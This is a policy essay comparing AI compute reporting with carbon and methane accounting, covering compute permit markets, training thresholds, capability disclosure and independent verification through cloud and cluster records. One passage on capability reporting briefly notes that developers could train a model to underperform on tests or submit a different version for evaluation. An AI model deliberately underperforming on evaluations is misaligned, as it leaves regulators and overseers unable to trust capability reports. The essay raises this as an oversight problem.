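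Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants developers to slow down, and thinks almost any agreement to do so would fail if a company could secretly carry on with unmonitored chips. An auditor would therefore have to check that the recorded chips did what the company claims and that the company has no others. The second check, for completeness, is likely to be harder because the auditor is looking for chips that aren't in the records.

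*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could count its compute this way. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, chip type and user. It converts different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, much as carbon accountants convert methane into CO2 equivalent. It sorts the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. To help outsiders judge the sorting, it also describes a random sample of, say, 30 of the projects it classed as not improving capabilities.

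Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely. They also think their basic method would not hold up if companies had a strong reason to cheat, as they would under an enforced slowdown. They believe additional auditing could keep the error at around 6% even then, but that figure is a design target for a system nobody has yet run.

### Tradable permits

Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, goes further and proposes a market modelled on the EU ETS. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and signs of capability, and would cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for the compute they used and could trade them with one another. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would feed into a risk multiplier:

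permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

Christoph doesn't suggest values for the multiplier, but made-up ones show the effect. For a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would need permits for 3 × 10^26. The second developer could save almost half its permit costs by matching the first one's safeguards, so safety work would have a direct financial return. Regulators would enforce the system with random audits and escalating penalties. If they auctioned the permits, the revenue could pay for auditors and evaluators in countries that have few.

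As evidence that such a market can work, Christoph notes that emissions covered by the EU scheme have fallen by roughly 47%, even though regulators issued too many permits early on and the price crashed. The scheme capped emissions and put a price on them, so the fall doesn't show what reporting would have achieved without the cap.

Christoph also concedes several limits. Compute is not itself a harm, so permits could be only one layer of regulation, alongside evaluations and incident reporting. Regulators would struggle to define which runs are high-stakes, and developers might split their work into smaller runs to stay below the thresholds. Governments might misuse the monitoring system to spy on private research. Christoph replies that bank regulators face similar trade-offs when they make banks hold more capital against riskier assets, and that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no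 pricing at all".

This reply doesn't address the subjectivity of the risk multiplier. Christoph prefers to regulate compute rather than capabilities because compute is a physical quantity, whereas judging capabilities is subjective. But someone has to judge how safe a developer is in order to set its multiplier, and in the example above that judgement changes the bill by almost a factor of two. The market would therefore depend on these judgements at least as much as on measurements of compute.

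A cap with tradable permits would also need far more accurate compute figures than a disclosure rule does. If a developer reports 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a model and the true figure is half that, its duties under California's law are the same, because the model is still above 10^26. If the developer had to buy a permit for every unit, the same error would double what it paid for permits. An error in the other direction would let it use compute it hadn't paid for, and the industry's total would exceed the cap without anyone knowing. Permits would have to be interchangeable between companies, so all companies would have to count abandoned runs the same way.

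*Building technology to drive AI governance*, an essay from the AI auditing group Transluce, describes continuous measurement of industrial CO2 as necessary for cap-and-trade and lists compute accounting as an early-stage AI counterpart. Cap-and-trade does not require continuous measurement, since plants in the EU ETS can also calculate their emissions from fuel records. Compute reporting still lacks the approved plan and accredited verifier that support those calculations.

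The way a regulator hands out permits can create further reasons to misreport. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) explains the two usual methods of giving them away free. With grandfathering, a company receives permits for a fixed share of its past emissions, such as 90%. A developer that expected this would want to overstate its compute in the early years and understate it afterwards. With benchmarking, the regulator sets a standard amount of emissions per unit of output, such as a tonne of steel, so efficient producers have permits to spare. It is hard to see what the unit of output would be for a training run.

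Bornstein and Bedi propose capping the compute used to run finished models instead, to save energy and help smaller companies compete. They estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer users' prompts, about as much as the largest training runs were approaching when they wrote. A cap on training would cover none of this. Their goals also conflict with Christoph's, because a market that rewards efficiency helps developers get more capability from each permit.

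### The order in which accounting standards developed

The AI Disclosures Project, led by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss, starts from financial accounting, which is older than carbon accounting and has more settled rules. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) describes how a private body of American accountants proposed "generally accepted accounting principles" after the stock market crash of 1929. These principles mostly standardised methods that businesses had developed over centuries to manage their own money.

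Congress passed laws in 1933 and 1934 that required companies that sell shares to the public to register and report regularly in a standard format, but left the details to accountants. Since 1973, a non-profit board has written the rules with the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

O'Reilly concludes that regulators should begin by requiring companies to disclose the measurements they already use to run their AI systems, because regulators working alone may come up with ideas that sound plausible but don't work. Registration is the exception and can come early, because it gives a government something to build on before it knows exactly what to regulate.

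The AI Disclosures Project's *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think it means* (2025) adds that a standard should start small and grow. Its example is computer networking. Most governments backed an elaborate seven-layer design, but it lost to the simpler internet protocols that a community of researchers had developed by trial and error.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent case in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*. The SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity risks in 2011, added a formal statement in 2018, and only in 2023 required companies to report serious incidents within four business days. Strauss and colleagues think companies adapted easily because the earlier guidance had prepared them.

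This history suggests that governments should first register large training runs and collect the chip-hour logs developers already keep. Accountants and engineers could then use those records to work out a common method. Duties and payments that depend on an exact figure would come last. Lawmakers have instead begun with exact thresholds, and a compute market introduced now would add payments before the method exists. Accountants had four decades between the crash and the 1973 board, but Christoph thinks governments have only two or three years before the shape of the industry is set.

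The project's experience gives some support to starting from existing records. The project admits in its foreword to O'Reilly's essay that it struggled at first to find a standard language for AI disclosures. It then turned to the logs and dashboards that technology companies already use internally, and chip-hours are the same kind of record.

A company designs its internal records for its own purposes, so a standard based on them may have the same gaps. The Frontier Model Forum's guidelines come from the industry, as O'Reilly's approach would recommend, and they allow the omissions that Casper and colleagues want to prohibit. Supporters of a compute standard therefore have to choose between a method that developers will readily adopt and one that is harder to game.

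Strauss and O'Reilly also support only part of this case. Strauss and colleagues reject "arbitrary technical thresholds" and would have companies report AI risks and incidents that matter to their investors. They support building a standard the way the accounting profession does, but not counting compute.

### What the argument depends on

A simple register of large training runs can tolerate rough figures, while a permit market can't. In one form or another, though, the case for copying carbon accounting depends on these claims:

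- Compute tracks capability closely enough, and for long enough, to justify building a reporting system around it.
- Regulators can draw a reporting boundary that developers can't easily move work across.
- Developers' estimates are accurate enough for the purpose, whether that is placing a model above or below a threshold or charging for each unit.
- Auditors can detect missing compute as well as errors in the compute that a company reports, and will say so even when the company is paying them.
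- A legal duty to report changes what companies do, even without a cap or a price, and survives changes of government.
- Lawmakers can still agree on a counting method after they have set the thresholds.

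## The case for reporting capabilities and company-wide risk instead

Many critics of compute reporting think compute is the wrong quantity to treat like carbon. A tonne of CO2 emitted this year warms the planet about as much as one emitted last year, but developers get more capability out of 10^25 FLOP every year. These critics want developers to report what their models can do, or how the whole company manages its risks, and would give the compute figure a smaller role or none.

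Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, set out much of this argument in 2024. She argued that smaller models were often beating larger ones, that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 had a clear scientific basis, and that a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Researchers have since quantified some of these points. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list the main objections in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

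### Why the same compute buys more capability

Researchers describe the gains from better algorithms and data in terms of effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a new method needs a fifth of the operations, the efficiency gain is 5, and a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves as much as a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP did under the old method.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year. He sees an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The table applies those rates to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

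| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute to match the model after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^22 FLOP |

At Ho's middle rate, a developer could match today's model a year from now with a training run at the EU threshold. At the slow rate, this would not be possible for more than three years.

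Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and other estimates are far from his. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each capability level with the least compute, and gets its 60-fold figure by weighting those levels subjectively. One reason for the spread is that developers often don't publish their training compute. Mandatory compute reports would help researchers measure how fast compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability, which is a reason to collect the figure even if the critics are right.

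The efficiency gain may also depend on the size of the run. In one experiment that Ho cites, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds for large runs, a regulator can't correct a threshold by dividing it by the same number every year.

Compute totals may also understate how much post-training adds to a model's capabilities. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), which was written with staff of Google DeepMind, a developer that such policies affect. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason through a problem before it answers. Existing laws count this compute but give each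 operation the same weight as one in pre-training. Epoch argues that an operation in this kind of reinforcement learning currently adds far more capability.

Epoch's main example compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50% on a set of hard maths problems. The later o1, at a high-effort setting, scored 77% and 95%. Epoch thinks OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but OpenAI has confirmed neither. o1 also spends longer on each answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training.

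DeepSeek's R1-Zero began reinforcement learning with a score of 10% on a maths competition and reached 71% after 8,000 steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. A developer that had used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training could add reinforcement learning in the same proportion and stay just under the EU threshold, with a total of 9.6 × 10^24.

A newer model may even use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 finding that OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Ranking the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

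Finally, some capability comes from compute that developers and customers use after training. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they use more compute to reason before answering. Software around a model can also give it a web browser, a coding environment or copies of itself to work with. A count of training compute can't include the compute used at this stage, however wide its boundary. Carbon accounting covers the equivalent stage, since a carmaker's Scope 3 emissions include those from the fuel its customers burn. A developer could estimate its customers' compute too, but the total would mostly reflect how popular the model was.

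### Pre-training still matters

Some critics went further and expected growth in pre-training to stop driving progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that relying on this growth was convenient for governments, because developers needed huge amounts of chips and energy, which regulators could track, and scaling laws roughly predicted what each run would produce.

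Pretraining has since sped up again, at least at OpenAI. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each predicts unseen text before post-training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the logarithmic measure OpenAI used had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

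This could help either side, depending on the cause. A compute report would have shown the change if OpenAI trained with much more compute, but would have missed most of it if OpenAI found more efficient methods. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) suggests a mixture, in which OpenAI fixed problems that had held back its pre-training for two years, applied the research it had built up in the meantime, and scaled up quickly. OpenAI's loss figures alone can't establish the cause, but they would be easier to interpret if the company had published the compute used for each model.

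Developers could disclose loss itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to use it to compare models and set shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR commentator who considers loss "directionally much better than just compute" because it also reflects gains in efficiency.

But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This omission can hide large differences in capability. GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). OpenAI also measured loss on its own code, so comparing its figures with other companies' would require a shared test text.

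### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept many of these limits. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they recommend it only as a first filter.

Erben and colleagues, whose study Heim co-wrote, would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time. For that purpose, the threshold only has to separate each year's largest training runs from the rest, so 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to indicate the same capabilities in 2026 as it did in 2023. The Commission can still designate a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

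A fixed threshold eventually fails even at this task, because developers keep training larger models. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Erben and colleagues' estimates of how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Near the top of that range, the AI Office would have far more models than it could examine closely. Erben and colleagues therefore advised the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it twice a year, considering how many models it captures, what recent models can do and how fast training is becoming more efficient.

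A regulator could also tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If a competitor then trained a model with 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and a model trained with 10^26 would no longer be covered, even though it would be no safer than before. Developers would find it hard to plan, and leading developers could influence the threshold by choosing what to reveal about their runs.

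Regular reviews are more predictable, but developers may time their releases around them. Training runs are growing so fast that a regulator that reviews the threshold every six months also has to allow for runs doubling in size between reviews. Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that monitors the evidence continuously and can call a review early.

Whichever method regulators use, they have to decide what the threshold is for. They must raise it as training runs grow if they want to keep examining about 15 leading models, but lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to catch every model above a certain level of capability. Raising it makes sense if the main danger comes from new capabilities, or if society learns to cope with older ones. It makes less sense for a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, because that help may be just as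 dangerous when a cheaper model provides it two years later.

Erben and colleagues also say their approach would fail altogether if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones through post-training that uses little compute, because capability would then rise while compute hardly changed. They saw no sign of this when they wrote. GPT-5 was a step in that direction, although Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. Epoch also expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute, so it agrees that compute can help identify models that need scrutiny. The disagreement is mainly about how long that will last and whether updating the threshold will be enough.

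Even if the filter works, that supports compute thresholds more than compute disclosure. A regulator needs to know whether a model is among the largest, but a more exact FLOP count would add little.

### Covering companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), proposes that characteristics of the company rather than the model trigger regulation. Its sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is illustrative, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say a law could use spending on compute instead.

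Supporters of company-wide reporting argue that companies change more slowly than training methods, so lawmakers would need to revise the rule less often. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products change constantly and can become risky overnight if the firm's processes fail. US law often regulates financial firms by features such as size, whereas it regulates drugs one product at a time.

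A report on each model's training compute would also miss dangers that have little to do with any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also create a risk by combining a model that is good at acting on its own with another that can provide detailed information about pathogens.

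Covering companies rather than individual models also avoids having to decide when an updated model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, and on how they looked for them. Developers would also report before making any decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially.

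This is like moving from the facility register to the company inventory in carbon accounting, and it raises some of the same problems. A company could spread its spending across subsidiaries to stay under the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that this would be obvious. Regulators would still need rules on which spending counts as AI research.

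The harder problem is that a small company could build a dangerous model. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million. A company with a $100 million budget could pay for several such runs and stay far below the $1 billion threshold, and the runs would produce more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no good answer to this, but they maintain that the largest developers will need their own rules anyway, because new risks are likely to appear there first.

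They also think a mixed approach, in which one large model brings the whole company under the rules, is a sensible intermediate step. The laws in California, New York and Illinois work much like this, but add a revenue test for the heavier duties.

### Borrowing the climate report without the carbon count

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, takes a different part of carbon reporting as its model. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July for testing, contains no formula for counting anything. It adapts the four-part structure that climate and sustainability reports already use:

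- Governance: how the board and senior managers oversee AI.
- Strategy: how AI affects the company's business, and how the company's use of AI affects people and the environment.
- Management of impacts, risks and opportunities: how the company finds them, ranks them and responds.
- Metrics and targets: how the company measures its performance and what it aims for.

The draft is meant for any company that develops or uses AI, such as a model developer or a bank. It shows companies how to report on AI under standards they may already follow, and it creates no new duties. These standards include those of the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) and the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, neither of which has a dedicated AI topic.

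Materiality determines what goes into such a report. Information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. Under financial materiality, which the ISSB uses, those readers are investors and lenders. Impact materiality covers effects on people, society and the environment, for readers such as governments and civil society groups. The European standards require companies to consider both. Partnership on AI tells companies to leave out anything that isn't material, even if a standard lists it, because important facts can be hard to find in long reports.

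This gives the company a lot of discretion. Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model gives a novice some help with growing a dangerous virus. Managers who expect to fix the problem before release might decide that investors don't need to know. A government concerned with impact would probably want to know at once. Under either kind of materiality, the company makes the first judgement, and outsiders can't easily challenge a decision about a test result they have never seen.

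Materiality applies to climate reports too, but their metrics include an emissions total that follows the Corporate Standard, so readers know what the number should include. Partnership on AI considers AI metrics too immature to standardize this way. Its draft asks companies to use their best judgement, and its examples include revenue growth, incident reports and audit results, but not training compute, so two developers could both follow it carefully and publish reports with no figure in common.

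Strauss and colleagues, who also want disclosure to depend on materiality, collected 7,856 AI-related event filings that 1,741 public companies made in the United States between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a language model to classify the tone of those with enough text, and about two-thirds were positive. The filings mostly covered deals and financial results, and rarely mentioned safety. Strauss and colleagues also cite research that found the AI risk sections of some annual reports to be mostly boilerplate. None of these companies had to follow detailed AI guidance, so the findings show what companies tend to disclose when they have broad discretion. Strauss and colleagues want the Securities and Exchange Commission to narrow that discretion by defining which AI incidents are material.

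When Strauss and colleagues wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, so the reporting system did not cover them at all. They propose changing the law so that companies raising money on the scale of OpenAI and Anthropic have to report publicly.

### Capability scores need counting rules too

If regulators asked developers to report capabilities instead of compute, the regulators would need to specify how to measure them. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize, which runs the test, on both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

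The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do with the right support, which matters when judging danger, while the lower score is better for comparing it with other developers' models. A law that required "the ARC-AGI-3 score" would let the company choose which one to report. Companies avoid a similar problem with electricity by publishing both location-based and market-based emissions. Developers could likewise report one result from a common setup and another from the best setup they could find.

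The choice of test can also change the apparent trend. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three measures of capability show faster progress around the time reasoning models arrived, while a fourth shows no change. The fourth uses a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. A reporting rule would therefore have to specify the test, the exact version of the model, the number of attempts, the tools and the thinking time.

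Even a detailed rule would leave room for error and manipulation. Erben and colleagues warn that scores can shift with the wording of a prompt, and that a model may fail a task it could do with a better prompt. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety. Developers could also train a model to underperform, or submit a different version from the one they sell. Varied tests with standard prompts would reduce some of these problems.

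Capability tests also become less useful once most models get nearly everything right, because the scores no longer separate them. A regulator then has to switch to a harder test and start a new data series. METR's model evaluators concluded in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Carbon accounting has kept the same unit, the tonne, even as accountants have revised their emission factors.

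Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if a law applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, developers would have an incentive to avoid it by not looking for those capabilities. If coverage depended on the company's spending instead, a developer would be covered regardless and would have to report whatever its tests found. It could still report less by running fewer tests, so the law would also have to set a minimum amount of testing.

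## The case for measurements that do not come from the company

The company supplies the information whether a law asks for compute, capability scores or an account of risk management. Some researchers accept a standard counting method but argue that such a system also needs a source of data the company doesn't control. A company can follow the method exactly and still report the wrong total if the method leaves something out, and outsiders who have only the company's figures may never notice.

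The main evidence comes from methane, which oil and gas companies have long estimated and which scientists can now measure from the air.

### Why methane is hard to calculate

Some large power stations have instruments in the chimney that continuously record the concentration of CO2 and the flow of exhaust gas. Multiplying the two gives the mass of CO2 released. Most other reported emissions come from calculations like the bakery's. Calculation works fairly well for CO2 from burning fuel, because almost all the carbon in the fuel ends up in the air and the company knows how much fuel it bought.

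A chimney monitor replaces an estimate of emissions with a measurement, but it belongs to the power station, so outsiders still don't have independent data. The fuel supplier's invoices are closer to independent, since another company wrote them.

Methane emissions are mostly gas that escapes unburned, and leaks that no one notices don't appear on an invoice. Companies and governments therefore tend to count equipment and multiply the count by an emission factor for each type. If a few faulty sites release most of the gas, a factor based on typical equipment will miss much of the total.

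### Methane measured from the air

Evan Sherwin and colleagues combined nearly one million aerial measurements of US oil and gas sites in a study that AP (2024) reported on. The flights covered six regions that account for 52% of US onshore oil production and 29% of gas production. On average, 2.95% of the gas produced escaped, roughly three times the government's national estimate. The rate was 0.75% in one region and 9.63% in another. Fewer than 2% of well sites accounted for at least half of all well-site emissions.

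*Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) mapped whole regions instead of individual sites. The researchers flew an instrument called MethaneAIR on a jet at about 12 km, more than 30 times, over 12 regions that produce 70% of US onshore oil and gas. After subtracting methane from farms, landfills and coal mines, they estimated the industry's emissions at about 8 million tonnes a year, which is 1.6% of the gas produced and about five times the EPA's figure. Each flight lasted about two hours in daylight, so a single flight can't show how emissions change overnight or from week to week.

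MacKay and colleagues found a lower leak rate than Sherwin's team but a larger gap with the official figure. The two gaps must therefore be measured against different official baselines, so they aren't directly comparable.

The gap was smaller in data from MethaneSAT, a satellite launched in March 2024 by the Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group. According to MethaneSAT's website, oil and gas emissions were 50% higher than in the EPA's inventory and a widely used global database. In *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins*, Williams, Benmergui and colleagues (2026) used the satellite's data for six regions in North America, Central Asia and the Middle East, and found that official inventories were also consistently too low for individual counties and districts. Leak rates ranged from 0.6% of marketed gas in the Appalachian Basin to more than 20% in a basin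 in Iraq, according to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*.

An earlier synthesis of US field studies, *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions*, put measured emissions at 1.5 to 2 times the official estimate and traced most of the difference to storage tanks and leaking equipment. The size of the gap depends heavily on the method, the region and the baseline, but measured emissions exceeded the baseline in all of these comparisons.

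Most of these studies test national inventories, which governments compile, so they don't show that any particular company misreported. The evidence on companies' own reports is narrower but more striking. *Quantifying Methane Emissions from Oil Fields in the Central Valley of CA* measured gas that operators vent from oil wells. In 2023, operators in Kern County reported 53 tons of methane from this source. A single well releasing 6 kg an hour would emit that much in a year, and the study measured one releasing methane at nearly that rate. Its estimate for just two of the county's oil fields was orders of magnitude above the reported total. *Methane Venting at Cold Heavy Oil Production with Sand (CHOPS) Facilities*, an aerial survey of Canadian heavy-oil wells, also found venting to be "significantly underreported".

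Reporting thresholds may explain part of the shortfall, since the US register leaves out smaller facilities. *Recent Advances Toward Transparent Methane Emissions Monitoring*, a review, describes heavy-oil sites that release measurable amounts of methane but report zero because they are below a threshold. A register can therefore miss a large share of emissions even if every report in it follows the rules.

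Outside measurements also have large errors. *Origins of Oil and Gas Sector Methane Emissions* reports on a survey of 508 sites in British Columbia, made with a laser mounted on an aircraft. The uncertainty for a single pass over a source ran from −69% to +113%, and several passes narrowed it to between −46% and +54%. One reading would be a poor basis for a fine, although random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of sites. Many sources also release gas only some of the time, as *Intercomparison of Three Continuous Monitoring Systems on Operating Oil and Gas Sites* points out, so a survey every three months can easily miss them. On-site monitors can run continuously, but installing them requires the operator's cooperation or a legal duty.

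### Tracking individual facilities

A regulator who wants to challenge a company's report needs to know which facility the methane came from. Williams and colleagues explain that some satellites can identify the facility. Those run by GHGSat and Carbon Mapper show details 25 to 30 metres across, which is often enough to link a plume to one facility, but they detect only large releases. Other satellites measure the total for a region, including many small leaks, without identifying who is responsible.

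The MethaneSAT satellite mapped areas 220 to 440 km wide in 4 km squares, so it could compare neighbouring districts. It stopped operating in June 2025, after 15 months. More than a dozen other methane-sensing satellites are in orbit, but independent monitoring depends on someone keeping them running.

### What changed after the measurements

The measurements have improved the data more than they have reduced emissions. In 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimated that the world's energy-related methane emissions were about 80% higher than countries had reported to the United Nations, according to Nucleation Capital's *IEA's Global Methane Tracker 2025*. For many countries that publish little, the IEA now bases its estimates on measured data (*Global Methane Tracker 2026 Documentation*, 2026).

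The IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026) found no sign that methane emissions from fossil fuels fell in 2025. Emissions per unit of oil and gas produced had dropped by about 10% since 2019, but higher output offset this reduction. From 2030, the EU will require imported oil, gas and coal to meet a limit on methane per unit of fuel. Importers will need credible figures from producers outside the EU, which gives independent measurement a commercial use.

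The United States has moved the other way. After MethaneSAT published its results, a senator challenged the EPA over the gap. The agency told Gizmodo that the satellite data didn't overlap in time with any figures it had published, and it didn't say whether it would revise them. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that oil and gas companies have tried to weaken methane reporting while preserving the federal system they rely on. In October, AP's *Trump plans to loosen restrictions on methane emissions from oil drilling* (2026) described a plan to relax the main federal rule on such emissions. Rob Jackson, a climate scientist at Stanford, told AP in 2024 that researchers had been documenting the gap for more than a decade, "and yet nothing changes."

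Independent data can show that a reported figure is wrong, but someone with authority still has to act on that evidence. The IEA adds that some rules work without an accurate emissions total. A government can require companies to find and repair leaks before anyone has measured them all, but a price on emissions needs more precise data.

### Declared and undeclared training runs

A training run releases nothing as distinctive as the methane above an oil field, which anyone with a suitable aircraft can measure. People outside a data centre can estimate how much power it draws, but they can't tell from this which model its chips are training, or whether they are training one at all. Independent checks on compute therefore depend mainly on records that other companies hold.

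Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, distinguish two tasks for a regulator, checking a figure that a developer has declared and finding a run that the developer never declared. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 3 × 10^25. The European Commission knows that the model exists and can ask for the calculation. If the developer had instead kept the model secret, the Commission would have to discover it before it could ask anything. The methane equivalents are a low estimate for a known well and an abandoned well that isn't on any list.

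A regulator can begin checking a declared compute figure by comparing the developer's two estimates, one based on hardware and one on the model's design. But the developer supplies the information behind both, so a dishonest developer could, with care, make them agree. The main outside source of information is the cloud company that rented out the chips.

### What cloud providers' records can establish

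In compute accounting, the cloud provider estimates a customer's compute use from its billing records, which *Governing Through the Cloud* considers very difficult or impossible for the customer to alter. The provider multiplies the chip-hours by the chips' peak speed and by utilisation, the share of that speed the chips actually reached. It has to assume a figure for utilisation unless it also measures it.

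The assumed utilisation rate can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If a customer rents 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks, the chips would perform 9 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, just below the EU threshold. At 55%, they would perform 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. Many providers already collect more detailed hardware readings to maintain their systems, and these could narrow the range of estimates.

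Even an exact total would give only an upper bound on the compute used for any single training run, because the customer might have trained several smaller models or spent half the time running a finished model for users.

The bound is most informative when it is low. If a customer's chips couldn't have performed 10^25 operations even at full speed, the regulator can rule out a run of that size with that provider. A high bound gives the regulator a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that a large run took place.

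Providers may be able to narrow the bound by distinguishing training from other work. A large training run tends to keep tens of thousands of linked chips busy at a fairly constant rate. Researchers have built software that classified AI jobs with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. But the people who assembled such datasets mostly ran the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial data centre. *Governing Through the Cloud* also warns that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

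A developer might also divide a run among several providers so that none of them records a total above the threshold. This becomes harder as runs grow. For a run ten times the threshold, the developer would need more than ten providers to keep every part below it, and few companies have that much capacity to rent out. But providers would have to share information about their customers to detect a divided run, which could expose trade secrets or conflict with competition law.

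In a small 2026 test, estimates of a training run's size made from external signals, without relying on the developer's account, had a median error of 10.4%. They were less accurate against deliberate misreporting.

### Looking for runs nobody declared

To find an undeclared training run, a regulator first needs to know who could have carried it out. Governments could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent chips above a certain scale, and those customers' ultimate owners. Banks already make similar checks to prevent money laundering. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, called for a basic version covering foreign customers. This would give the regulator a short list of companies to question, but it wouldn't cover developers that own their chips.

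A register of large computing clusters would help with those. Regulators could compile one from public statements, mandatory reports and chip makers' sales records. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That many chips working together could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks at the rate *Governing Through the Cloud* assumes. The register would show that Meta had the means to exceed the US state thresholds, but not whether it had.

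Governments could also use satellite images, energy data and other intelligence to look for unregistered clusters. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping this as a last resort, for developers suspected of persistent fraud, because it is intrusive.

Outside estimates of the world's computing capacity could help show whether a register is complete. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. In 2026, it reported that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped, a measure of how fast they can move data, was growing about fourfold a year. If a register grew much more slowly than the supply of chips, officials would have reason to suspect that clusters were missing. But these are industry-wide totals, and the Nvidia figure leaves out other makers' chips, including the ones Google designs for itself.

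Regulators could instead estimate pre-training compute from a finished model's scores on standard tests, using scaling laws in reverse, as Erben and colleagues propose. This method needs no sensitive information and could flag a model that performs far better than expected from its declared compute.

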